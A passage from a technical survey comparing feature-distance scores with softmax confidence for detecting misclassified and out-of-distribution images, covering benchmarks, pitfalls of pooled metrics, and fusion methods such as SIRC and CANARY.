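| DINOv2 teacher alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Training with the teacher helped on both tasks, but an unknown tissue type remains very hard to detect. An engineer who has the compute to run a second network could use the unmodified teacher to catch images of another kind, which it detected far better than the retrained ResNet-50 did. Contrastive training helped nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10, but here it raised the Mahalanobis FPR@95 on images of another kind to 32.0%.

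### Checks before deployment

Classification accuracy will not reveal a bad choice of features. Franchi and colleagues trained two small networks that both reached about 99% accuracy on a toy problem, yet the features of the two classes overlapped in one and separated clearly in the other. An engineer can check the features directly:

- Compute the nearest-prototype accuracy and the within-to-total variance ratio at the chosen layer. Low accuracy suggests that the layer is too early, and a ratio below 0.2 suggests that it may have collapsed.
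- Compare the average squared Mahalanobis distance of held-out normal images to their own prototypes with the number of features. A much larger average means that the covariance matrix has too little data or that the held-out images differ from the training set.
- Plot the score against feature length for normal images, and score some plain black images and random noise. A strong correlation, or noise that passes as normal, is a reason to try rescaling.
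- Count the classes among the normal images that the detector rejects. At 95% acceptance on ImageNet, Müller and Hein's SwinV2-B rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before rescaling and 728 after. With 50 test images per class, random rejection would reach about 923, so the score still treated some classes as less familiar than others.
- Retrain the network without a few of the known classes and test whether the score flags them. Deleting only their prototypes is not enough, because the network has already learned features for those classes. Test images of a completely different kind separately, since a detector can do very well on those and badly on unknown classes, as the DINOv2 teacher did.

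## Comparing distance with output confidence on image classifiers

Most of the results so far concern images of unknown classes. An engineer also needs to know whether a distance score finds more of the classifier's own mistakes than its output probabilities do. Published comparisons disagree, partly because researchers set up their tests differently.

### Rules for a fair test

Every score should be tested on the same frozen network. Jaeger and colleagues point out that retraining the classifier changes which predictions are wrong, so a method that does this can raise its AUROC just because the network makes extra mistakes that are easy to detect.

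Each step also needs its own images. The engineer computes prototypes and covariance from the training set, chooses settings such as the layer or the number of neighbours on a validation set, and tests the method on a third set. If the validation set includes OOD images, they should come from different datasets than the OOD test images.

Output-based scores need to be computed as carefully as distance scores. On the CIFAR-10 vision transformer whose probabilities often rounded to 1, Mahalanobis distance had an AURC × 1,000 of 1.48. MSP had 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic but 3.48 in 32-bit, so rounding alone would have moved it from ahead of Mahalanobis distance to behind it.

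A single output-based score is not enough to handle both unknown and misclassified images either. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, replacing MSP with the largest class score lowered AURC from 321 to 270 when the unknown images came from TinyImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet, but raised it from 70 to 88 for misclassified CIFAR-100 images.

Training the network several times from different random seeds shows how much of a difference between scores is due to chance. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained three CIFAR-100 networks and tested them on OOD images that look very different from the training data. Nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 80.9% and MSP 79.3%, but MSP's standard deviation across networks was 1.0 point. This 1.6-point gap could easily change with three other networks. Comparing the two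 scores within each network before averaging removes the variation they share.

Researchers should report results separately for misclassified images, known classes in changed conditions, and unknown classes. When Jaeger and colleagues test unknown classes, they leave out the normal images that the classifier got wrong. In the usual out-of-distribution (OOD) test, a score gets credit for accepting those images even though the predictions are wrong.

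### How pooling can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test set mixes misclassified images with images of unknown classes, and a good score should rank both below the correct predictions. The pooled AUROC is then an average of the AUROC for each kind of bad case, weighted by how many there are:

pooled AUROC = (n₁ · AUROC₁ + n₂ · AUROC₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

This follows from the definition, because every pair of one correct and one bad case belongs to one kind or the other. Suppose MSP is better at finding misclassified images and a distance score is better at finding unknown classes:

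| Bad cases in the test | MSP | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 misclassified | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 100 unknown | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 100 misclassified and 100 unknown | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 100 misclassified and 900 unknown | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The distance score performs better than output confidence when there are more than two unknown images per misclassified one. In a benchmark, this ratio usually depends on the size of the available collections, not on how often unknown inputs occur in practice. For example, Li and colleagues test an ImageNet classifier with 81.8% accuracy, which makes about 9,100 errors on the 50,000 standard test images. One of their OOD collections, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images, more than five times the number of errors.

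Averaging the results of separate tests can cause the same problem. The table shows AURC × 1,000 for the CIFAR-10 vision transformer, where lower is better:

| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| Corrupted images | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| Unknown: CIFAR-100 | 192 | 185 |
| Unknown: house numbers | 404 | 410 |
| Unknown: TinyImageNet | 208 | 185 |
| Average | 162.9 | 159.5 |

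Mahalanobis distance has the better average AURC, although its AURC is 56% higher on normal images and 64% higher on corrupted ones. The three tests on unknown classes determine almost the whole average, because every accepted image in them counts as an error, which makes their AURC large.

### The 2022 benchmarks

Jaeger and colleagues ran the first large test that covered all these kinds of failure. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, a regrouped version of ImageNet, animal photographs from wildlife cameras, and tissue slides from several hospitals. To test changed conditions, they corrupted images in 15 ways at five strengths, or used subclasses and hospitals missing from the training data. To test unknown classes, they used other datasets or classes left out of training.

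Softmax scores performed best overall. Either the plain maximum softmax probability (MSP) or its average over 50 randomized runs was best or close to best on normal images and under changed conditions, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Three methods that train a network to predict its own confidence did not perform as well outside the settings they were proposed for.

The researchers tested Mahalanobis distance only on the vision transformers. It had a higher (worse) AURC than plain MSP in all 12 tests on known classes, six with normal images and six in changed conditions. Although it did worse overall, it had a lower AURC than plain MSP in eight of the 11 tests on unknown classes, and it also beat the largest class score in those eight.

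*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about misclassification after comparing nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. The scores included the Trust Score, DUQ, groups of independently trained networks and several ways of adding randomness to the network's weights. None consistently outperformed the softmax baseline at finding misclassified images, and better OOD detection did not always bring better misclassification detection.

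This is weaker evidence against prototype distance than it may seem, because the Trust Score usually uses nearest training examples, DUQ needs special training, and the list did not include Mahalanobis distance. Later medical benchmarks are more favourable to hidden-layer scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that these scores can outperform probability scores in those benchmarks, depending on how varied the data are and how the classes are structured.

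### Twenty scores on two architectures

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many more feature-based scores. Their datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100, which groups the CIFAR-100 classes into 20 broader ones. They trained VGG-13, a small convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They varied the training method and the use of dropout (switching off random units during training), and used five seeds per combination of architecture and training method.

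The OOD images came from six collections of scenes, house numbers and textures. The researchers used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to measure how closely each collection resembled the training data. They computed four distances between each collection and the training classes, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the collections into near, mid and far groups. The order of the collections was much the same with three versions of CLIP.

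Eleven of the 20 scores came from the output side. They included MSP, entropy, energy, the largest class score and GEN, a variant of entropy. The other nine used the penultimate features:

- CTM uses the cosine similarity between the features and the class prototypes.
- fDBD uses the distance from the features to the boundaries between classes.
- NNGuide adjusts an output-based score by the input's similarity to its nearest training examples.
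- PCA reconstruction error rebuilds the features from the main directions of the training data and measures what is missing. A kernel version does the same after a non-linear transformation.
- Residual measures the part of the features outside a main subspace, as ViM does, but without adding the class scores. The list included both.
- The last two were Mahalanobis distance and NeCo, a score derived from neural collapse.

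The list did not include Mahalanobis++, relative Mahalanobis distance or plain nearest-neighbour distance, so the study cannot rank those.

To avoid naming a winner on the strength of a tiny difference, the researchers ranked the scores as follows:

1. Rank all scores within each block, where a block is one combination of training set, training method, OOD collection and metric (AURC or AUGRC).
2. Use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
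3. If they do, compare every pair of scores and correct for the large number of comparisons.
4. Link the scores whose difference is not significant, and find the largest groups in which every score is linked to every other.

The top group is the one that contains the score with the best average rank. For example, if MSP ranks first and its gap to Mahalanobis distance is significant but its gap to entropy is not, the top group can include entropy but not Mahalanobis distance. The test may find differences significant too readily because AURC and AUGRC results from the same images count as separate blocks, even though they are not independent.

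Probability scores led on misclassified images for both architectures, with GEN and MSP in the top groups. For unknown classes, the leading scores depended on the architecture:

| OOD images | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and largest class score, often NNGuide | No consistent leader; both reconstruction errors, ViM, pNML, NNGuide and largest class score all appear |
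| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

On VGG-13, the features became more useful as the OOD images became less like the training data. Output-based scores still performed best on near-OOD images and were competitive on mid-OOD ones. This fits the earlier Gaussian model, in which output confidence cannot detect an input that is equally unusual for every class.

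On the vision transformer, the leading feature-based scores measured departures from the main directions of the training data rather than distance to prototypes. The researchers count pNML as an output-based score, but it also depends on the features. It estimates how much the prediction could change if the final layer were refitted with the new image under each possible label. This change is larger when the features point in directions that were rare in training, so pNML's success supports the same explanation as the success of Residual and ViM.

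Mahalanobis distance rarely ranked in the top groups, though it did for far images on VGG-13 networks trained with Deep Gamblers, a method whose training loss includes an option to abstain. This is consistent with its wins over MSP in the 2022 benchmark, because that benchmark did not include the reconstruction and residual scores.

Dividing the images into three groups instead of two also affects the conclusions. When they were divided only into near and far, the top-performing set on far images for the CIFAR-100 vision transformer contained eight scores. With a mid group added, kernel reconstruction error led on mid images, and Residual and ViM led on far ones. The study did not test known classes in changed conditions, so the 2022 results remain the main evidence for that case.

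### Filtering the features before scoring

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested whether removing minor directions from the features improves the scores. Their filter replaces z with

ẑ = P Pᵀ (z − μ) + μ

where μ is the mean of the training features and the columns of P are their widest directions. The engineer keeps enough directions to preserve a chosen share of the variance. The global version uses one set of directions for all classes. The class-predicted version uses the mean and directions of the class that the network chose.

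The gains below are reductions in AUGRC, on a scale that the study has multiplied up from the raw area:

| Score and filter | Architecture | Average gain | Wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA reconstruction error, class-predicted | VGG-13 | 38.6 | 32 / 0 |
| Mahalanobis, global | VGG-13 | 24.1 | 50 / 14 |
| PCA reconstruction error, class-predicted | Vision transformer | 11.6 | 26 / 6 |
| GradNorm, class-predicted | Vision transformer | 5.9 | 25 / 7 |

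GradNorm is an output-side score that measures how much a training step on the input would change the network's weights. On VGG-13, the global filter also improved CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70% to 80% of comparisons, while the class-predicted filter made CTM significantly worse. On the vision transformer, the global filter improved most of the probability and class-score methods, but only by 0.50 to 0.65.

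After the researchers replaced each score with its best version, GradNorm on the vision transformer went from one top group to four. Mahalanobis distance on VGG-13 also had a large gain but was still not in any top group. The researchers chose the best versions using the same results they then ranked, so the improvements in rank are probably somewhat overstated.

The filter keeps the directions in which features vary most, but Kamoi and Kobayashi's detector identified images of house numbers using the directions in which features vary little. An engineer should therefore test the filter on the kind of OOD image that matters for the application. The researchers suggest one shared set of directions is enough for VGG-13 because its features are closer to neural collapse. They think the fine-tuned transformer keeps features from pretraining that a class-specific filter removes better than a shared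 one.

### Choosing a detector from neural-collapse measures

If the shape of the features determines which score works, an engineer might be able to choose a score without collecting OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe each network with eight measures of how closely it approaches neural collapse. Three of them cover how equal the prototypes are in length, how equal the angles between them are, and how close they are to being spread as widely as possible. Another three cover the same properties for the final layer's weight vectors. The last two are the within-to-between ratio and the alignment between weight vectors and prototypes.

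They first checked whether networks with similar collapse measures also rank the scores similarly. For every pair of network configurations, they compared the difference in these measures with the difference in the rankings. The correlation was 0.64, 0.68 and 0.31 for the three training methods on VGG-13, and 0.59 for the vision transformer, all statistically significant.

They then trained one logistic regression per score to predict whether that score would belong to the top group. The inputs were the eight measures, the name of the training dataset and whether the OOD images would be near, mid or far. They trained the regressions on data from VGG-13 networks and used them to make predictions for ResNet-18 networks, another convolutional design. This produced a shortlist for each network, with 4.2 to 6.5 scores on average.

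The researchers judged each shortlist by its regret, the AUGRC of its best member minus the AUGRC of the best score overall. They compared it with always using CTM, which was the strongest fixed choice:

| OOD images | Regret of shortlist | Regret of always using CTM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1.02 | 2.07 | 51% |
| Mid | 1.18 | 3.52 | 67% |
| Far | 0.39 | 2.40 | 84% |

The comparison favours the shortlist because its regret is calculated from its best member, chosen in hindsight, while the fixed choice has only one member. Suppose a shortlist contains scores with AUGRCs of 26, 30 and 41, and the best of all 20 scores has an AUGRC of 25. The shortlist's regret is 1, but an engineer who picks its third score gets an AUGRC 16 points above the best. A fixed shortlist of about five generally good scores would have been a better baseline.

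The collapse measures seem to contain useful information, because regret was still only 1.45, 1.44 and 0.40 when the name of the training dataset was withheld. CTM tended to make the shortlist when the classes were tight and the weight vectors lined up with the prototypes, and fDBD when they did not. However, the engineer must predict how unfamiliar the OOD images will be, and the researchers tested the transfer only from one convolutional design to another. When they restricted the choice to output-side scores, the shortlist did worse than a fixed score on far images, with a regret of 4.99 against 3.77.

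### One measure for errors and unknown classes

A system in use faces misclassified images and unknown classes together. Li and colleagues therefore propose a measure for a system that uses two scores, one to detect OOD inputs and one to detect misclassifications. The system accepts a prediction only if both scores reach their thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted images that are normal and correctly classified, and recall is the number of correct acceptances divided by the number of normal images. The F1 score combines the two:

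F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the test has 100 normal images, of which the network classifies 80 correctly, and 100 images of unknown classes. The system accepts 70 of the correct predictions, 5 misclassified images and 15 unknown ones. Precision is 70/90, recall is 70/100, and F1 is 0.74. With perfect scores, the system would accept exactly the 80 correct predictions and get an F1 of 0.89, so F1 also depends on the network's accuracy.

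DS-F1 is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds, where DS stands for "double scoring". DS-AURC extends AURC similarly, using the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds can achieve at each share of normal images accepted. Accepted OOD images count as errors.

The next table shows AURC × 1,000 for single scores and DS-AURC × 1,000 for pairs. The CIFAR-100 network is a convolutional ResNet-18, and the ImageNet network is DeiT-B, a vision transformer. The near and far groups here come from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark.

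| Training data and OOD group | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | MSP with Mahalanobis | MSP with nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 203 | 340 | 221 | 202 | 197 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 368 | 465 | 347 | 355 | 335 |
| ImageNet, near | 241 | 252 | 261 | 226 | 229 |
| ImageNet, far | 98 | 99 | 103 | 77 | 79 |

Mahalanobis distance alone performed worse than MSP in every comparison, and nearest-neighbour distance alone beat MSP only on far images for CIFAR-100. Adding either distance to MSP improved the result, mostly on far images, but the best F1 changed much less. On ImageNet, adding Mahalanobis distance raised the best F1 from 70.55% to 70.56% for near images and from 79.05% to 79.26% for far ones. An engineer who uses the threshold with the best F1 would therefore gain little from adding this distance.

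These figures also overstate how well the pairs perform, because the measure sets the thresholds using the test images. A pair can never do worse than MSP alone by this measure, since the second threshold can be low enough to accept everything. The researchers ran one check with separate data, using CIFAR-10 as the OOD images for choosing the thresholds and handwritten digits as those for the test. The second score in this check was ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before computing the output.

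| System | F1 on the test |
|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4% |
| ReAct | 24.9% |
| Both, thresholds from validation images | 26.0% |
| Both, best thresholds for the test | 31.9% |

The pair kept a small lead, but thresholds from the wrong kind of OOD image cost it almost 6 points.

One result in the appendix looks like a mistake. The rule accepts an image only if both scores pass, so swapping their roles should not change the result. Yet DS-F1 on near images is 67.46% with ViM as the OOD score and MSP as the misclassification score, and 47.25% with the roles reversed. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that ViM is especially poor at finding misclassified images.

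Better training helped more than a second score in some tests. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network with SURE+, a recipe that blends training images and averages the network's weights over time. This raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7% and cut DS-AURC with MSP alone from 202 to 173 on near images. Adding a second score on the ordinary network never brought it below 196. On a large ImageNet transformer, adding Mahalanobis distance lowered DS-AURC on near images from 168 to 155 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 156.0 to 154.6 after SURE+.

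### Vision-language models

Distance to class examples appears to beat output confidence at finding misclassified images in vision-language models such as CLIP. These models turn images and text into vectors in a common space. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a husky" and picking the closest. A softmax over the similarities gives the usual confidence score. Image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, so their similarity may reflect that gap as well as the content of the image.

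Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, compare images with other images instead. They reduce the image vectors to 128 dimensions and fit a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance to the labelled training images of each class. For a new image, they compute its density under every class and apply a softmax to the log densities. This gives a geometric probability g for the class that CLIP chose. The final uncertainty is

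1 − (p_max + g)/2

where p_max is CLIP's own MSP. The predicted class stays the same, so both scores judge the same errors. The table shows results for the smallest CLIP model in the study:

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.0% | 80.7% | 87.5% |
| Flowers | 63.8% | 86.3% | 97.6% |
| Food | 81.2% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| Satellite images | 36.0% | 63.3% | 96.4% |
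| Textures | 42.9% | 77.0% | 91.1% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the geometry. In a separate test, g alone had an AUROC of 87.7% on ImageNet, 95.4% on flowers, 93.2% on food, 98.4% on satellite images and 87.0% on textures. Lin and colleagues do not say which CLIP model they used in that test, so the comparison with the table is approximate. On textures, a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted every wrong one.

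However, the two scores use different information. CLIP classifies these images without having trained on the datasets' labels, while the Gaussians use labelled examples of every class. Applying a softmax to their densities turns them into a second classifier, and g is the probability this classifier gives to CLIP's answer. As in the two-prototype example, any distance common to all classes cancels. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier with labelled examples can detect the mistakes of one without them. The study did not test a fairer baseline, the MSP of an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same image vectors.

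An engineer with labelled images might do better to improve the predictions. TrustVLM, which compares each image with the average image vector of each class, also changed the predictions and reached 99.0% accuracy on flowers with a larger CLIP model. Lin and colleagues' method left that model's accuracy at 67.7% but had a higher AUROC, 98.3% against TrustVLM's 89.2%. At a threshold that keeps 95% of its correct predictions, Lin and colleagues' method accepts 2.5% of its errors. It rejects about 35% of all images and still has an error rate of 1.2% among the rest, while TrustVLM has an error rate of 1.0% without rejecting any. Because the less useful system can have the higher AUROC, a fair test compares the methods on the same classifier with its predictions unchanged.

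On ImageNet, the method beat the others with only 10 labelled images per class. With fewer than about 400 images per class, keeping only the variance of each feature worked better than estimating a full covariance matrix.

Its advantage is less secure in changed conditions. Lin and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested the larger CLIP model on three altered versions of the dataset:

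| Test images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 81.3% | 86.2% |
| Artificially corrupted photographs | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| Natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 76.1% | 68.8% |

On the third set, comparing an image with typical members of its class made the confidence score worse. TrustVLM did even worse, at 64.3%. Both methods rely on correctly classified images resembling the training images, which is less likely when the test images are unusual examples of their classes.

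### Which family leads in each case

Near, mid and far in this table refer to the CLIP-based groups. The table omits the vision-language results because their distance score had access to labels that the output-based score lacked.

| Bad case | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified normal image | Probability scores. They led in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests, and nothing consistently beat softmax on Bernhardt and colleagues' six medical datasets. | Probability scores. MSP beat Mahalanobis distance on all six datasets in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, and probability scores also led in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's. |
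| Known class in changed conditions | Softmax scores, best or close to best in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, which did not test Mahalanobis distance on these networks. | Softmax scores. MSP beat Mahalanobis distance in all six of Jaeger and colleagues' tests. |
| Unknown class, near | Energy and largest class score, in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's VGG-13 tests. | No consistent leader in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests. |
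| Unknown class, mid | Prototype and boundary scores (CTM, fDBD), level with energy, in the same VGG-13 tests. | Kernel reconstruction error, in the same study. |
| Unknown class, far | CTM, fDBD and NNGuide, in the same VGG-13 tests. | Residual, ViM and pNML, in the same study. Rescaled Mahalanobis distance, absent from that study, beat MSP on all 12 of Janiak and colleagues' ImageNet transformers, averaged over mixed OOD collections. |

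## Combining the two signals and setting a threshold

The network computes its output probabilities anyway, so a distance score is useful only if it adds information to them. Testing how well the distance score ranks errors by itself doesn't show whether it does. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors and maximum softmax probability (MSP) flags 80 of them. A distance score that flags 70 of those same 80 adds nothing, while one that flags only 30 errors is more useful if MSP missed 15 of those 30.

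### A fusion that made the ranking worse

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and compared five scores on the frozen network. The distance score divides each feature by its standard deviation and takes the root-mean-square distance to the predicted class's prototype. The prototypes were computed from about 90 correctly classified images per class that were not used to train the network. The fused scores come from logistic regressions fitted on another 1,000 images to predict errors from MSP and entropy, with or without distance. The last three columns of the table show the number of errors among the most trusted of the 10,000 test images.

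| Score | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Errors in top 5,000 | In top 8,000 | In top 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8.6 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8.6 | 8 | 98 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 18.5 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8.6 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 13.6 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Wrong predictions lay farther from their prototypes on average (0.71 against 0.56), so distance did contain some information. Yet adding it to MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC by 0.042. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for this drop, so the choice of test images does not explain it. Most of the drop came from confident predictions, where the fused score missed four times as many errors as MSP.

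Gogulapati suggests a reason without testing it. Most MSPs are very close to 1, but a few low ones increase the standard deviation, which the regression uses as its unit. Differences between confident predictions are tiny in that unit, so noise in the distance can change their order.

The fitted coefficients support this explanation. If the probabilities are accurate, a prediction with an MSP of 0.99 is 100 times as likely to be wrong as one with an MSP of 0.9999. But in the three-signal regression, the differences in MSP and entropy together raise its log-odds of error by only 0.44, assuming the rest of each prediction's probability is on one other class. One standard deviation of distance changes the log-odds by 0.59, which is enough to reverse which prediction is ranked as more likely to be wrong.

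The experiment covers one network, one dataset and one training run, with no shifted images or unknown classes. The distance measure is simple and ignores correlations between features and any sub-clusters within a class. Its rank correlation with MSP was only about 0.39, so the two signals differed considerably, but the difference did not help to find errors in this experiment.

### Rules that protect the confidence ranking

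Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, wanted a system to reject both misclassified images and images of unknown classes. Their feature scores, such as the length of the feature vector, help detect unknown classes but hardly separate right from wrong predictions on known classes. Adding such a score to MSP improves the detection of unknown classes but worsens the ranking of predictions on known ones, so the system accepts more misclassifications.

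Another problem with multiplying the two scores is that the ranking depends on where the feature score's zero lies. Suppose two predictions have MSPs of 0.9 and 0.6 and feature scores of 1 and 2. The products are 0.9 and 1.2, so the less confident prediction ranks first. Adding 10 to both feature scores changes nothing about the images, but the products become 9.9 and 7.2 and the order reverses.

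Their alternative, SIRC, uses the feature score f mainly when it is unusually low:

C = −(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−(f − a)/σ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of f on normal images, and a is three standard deviations below the mean of f. The second factor is 1.05 when f is average, 2 when f equals a, and 8.4 when f is five standard deviations below the mean. The ranking of ordinary images therefore stays close to their ranking by MSP. A prediction with an MSP of 0.99 and an f five standard deviations below the mean ranks about the same as one with an MSP of 0.92 and an average f.

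On convolutional networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, SIRC consistently matched or outperformed MSP at this combined task. In the next experiments, it did less well when the classes were familiar and only the conditions changed.

### Which part of distance survives fusion

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, separated the choices that go into a distance score and measured each one before and after fusion with MSP. They worked on the residual, the part of the features left after removing the directions in which the training images vary most. They varied how to find those directions, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with the training images of its predicted class or of all classes. For a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the effects on the AUROC of distance alone were:

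| Choice | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| Predicted class or all classes | 5.6 points |
| How to find the main directions | 2.1 points |
| How to measure distance | 1.5 points |

When the researchers combined each score with MSP, the advantage of using the predicted class shrank to about 0.2 points on every network. They call this conditional redundancy. An image that fits its predicted class poorly often lies towards another class, in which case MSP is already low. Most of the 5.6-point advantage came from information that the output probabilities also contain.

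The remaining advantage of the predicted-class distance matters more on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, fusion with a predicted-class distance still improved on MSP for every network. With an all-class distance, the gain was smaller, and on ViT-B/16 fusion did worse than MSP.

Shin and Kim's results do not support their claim that a distance score can avoid redundancy only if the main directions are removed first. On Swin-B, another vision transformer, fusion raised AUROC by 0.79 points, and varying the number of directions removed, even down to zero, changed the result by less than 0.1 points. Removing directions mainly saves memory. On ViT-B/16, it cuts the vector stored for each training image from 768 numbers to 256.

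The choice of distance measure had a modest effect. Across six networks, distance to neighbours in the predicted class gave an AUROC 0.3 to 2.2 points higher than Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance matrix. Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix for each class did slightly better than distance to neighbours on the two networks whose residuals were close to Gaussian, and worse on the other four.

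### The CANARY method

The resulting method, CANARY, needs no extra training of the network and no OOD images:

1. Take the features of the correctly classified training images. Compute their mean μ and the 512 directions in which they vary most, the columns of a matrix P.
2. For any image, compute the residual r = (I − PPᵀ)(z − μ), where I is the identity matrix.
3. Measure the distance d from a new image's residual to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
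4. Convert d into s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert MSP into s_m in the same way, so that a low value again means an unusually untrustworthy image.
5. Combine the two: S = w ln(s_m) + (1 − w) ln(s_r). Reject the images with the lowest S.

Converting the signals to shares solves the crowding problem in the logistic fusion, because correctly classified validation images then spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both scales, however tightly their MSPs bunch together. If a distance exceeds every distance in the validation set, s_r is 0 and its logarithm is undefined, so the software must set a small positive minimum for s_r.

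Suppose w = 0.8 and two images have these values:

| Image | s_m | s_r | 0.8 ln(s_m) | 0.2 ln(s_r) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.02 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −1.19 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.96 | −0.14 | −1.10 |

The system rejects X first, although the network is more confident about X than about Y. X is farther from its class than 98% of correctly classified validation images, and the logarithm makes such extreme values count heavily. If w is above about 0.82, the system rejects Y first.

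To choose w, Shin and Kim split the clean validation images in half, find the weight with the best AUROC on one half and check it on the other. They repeat this with five random splits. The chosen weights ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so MSP always counts for more than distance. A distance in the most extreme 1% lowers S as much as cutting s_m by about a fifth when w = 0.95, and as much as dividing s_m by 7 when w = 0.70.

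The same researchers tried a cruder rule that multiplies MSP itself by a share between 0 and 1, based on a different distance. AUROC fell by 5.6 to 10.6 points, probably because raw MSPs are nearly equal for confident predictions, so the share determines their ranking. For example, a prediction with an MSP of 0.9999 and a share of 0.3 scores 0.30, while one with an MSP of 0.90 and a share of 0.7 scores 0.63.

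### How much CANARY gains

The main test ran five ImageNet networks on images of known classes under 77 changed conditions: 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths each, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions. Across the 385 combinations of network and condition, CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.02 points.

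The 385 tests are not independent, because all but ten use corrupted copies of the same ImageNet photographs. A gain at one strength therefore makes a gain at the next more likely, and the sizes of the gains are more informative than their number. The table averages over the 77 conditions, except in the last column.

| Network | w | MSP's AUROC on clean images | Excess AURC × 1,000, MSP → CANARY | AUROC gain | AUROC gain on ImageNet-R |
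|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 87.8% | 58.2 → 57.8 | 0.08 points | 0.17 points |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 87.6% | 82.3 → 81.3 | 0.12 points | 0.62 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 87.1% | 61.4 → 56.9 | 0.45 points | 1.46 points |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 86.1% | 74.2 → 66.6 | 0.79 points | 1.91 points |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 84.8% | 87.5 → 78.0 | 0.88 points | 2.80 points |

CANARY rarely does harm, but its effect is usually small. The gains were largest where MSP was worst at ranking clean images, a pattern that Shin and Kim call the headroom law. An engineer can use this pattern to estimate the benefit before collecting any shifted images.

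A comparison of two ViT-B/16 versions with different fine-tuning tested whether the pattern came from differences in architecture. The version with the weaker MSP ranking (86.5% against 87.8%) gained 0.42 points, while the other gained 0.08. But fine-tuning also changes the features, so this comparison does not prove that MSP quality causes the difference.

On ImageNet-R, fDBD, the simpler, earlier score based on distance to class boundaries, had a higher AUROC than CANARY on all five networks, for example 85.6% against 82.9% on ViT-B/16. But fDBD fell below MSP in most of the 385 combinations, by up to 6.6 points. SIRC with a residual score matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 289 combinations, but lost 3.9 points of AUROC in its worst case. CANARY is more reliable across conditions, which is useful when the engineer does not know how the images will change.

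CANARY still misses an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. It adds about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card and stores 0.6 GB of residuals for ViT-B/16.

### Class spread as part of the signal

Cluster spread in the residual also helps predict which classes a network gets wrong. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Shin and Kim computed the variance of the residuals of correctly classified training images and compared it with the class's error rate on validation images. The rank correlation ranged from 0.44 for DINOv2 to 0.64 for ConvNeXt-B. These correlations are moderate and describe whole classes, not individual images.

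CANARY probably benefits from cluster spread indirectly. Step 4 compares each distance with the distances for validation images pooled across all classes. Ordinary members of a widely spread class have larger distances than those of a tight class, so they get a lower s_r. Dividing each distance by its class's typical distance would remove this penalty. This makes sense for detecting novel inputs but could discard a useful signal about misclassification.

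### Why the two results are compatible

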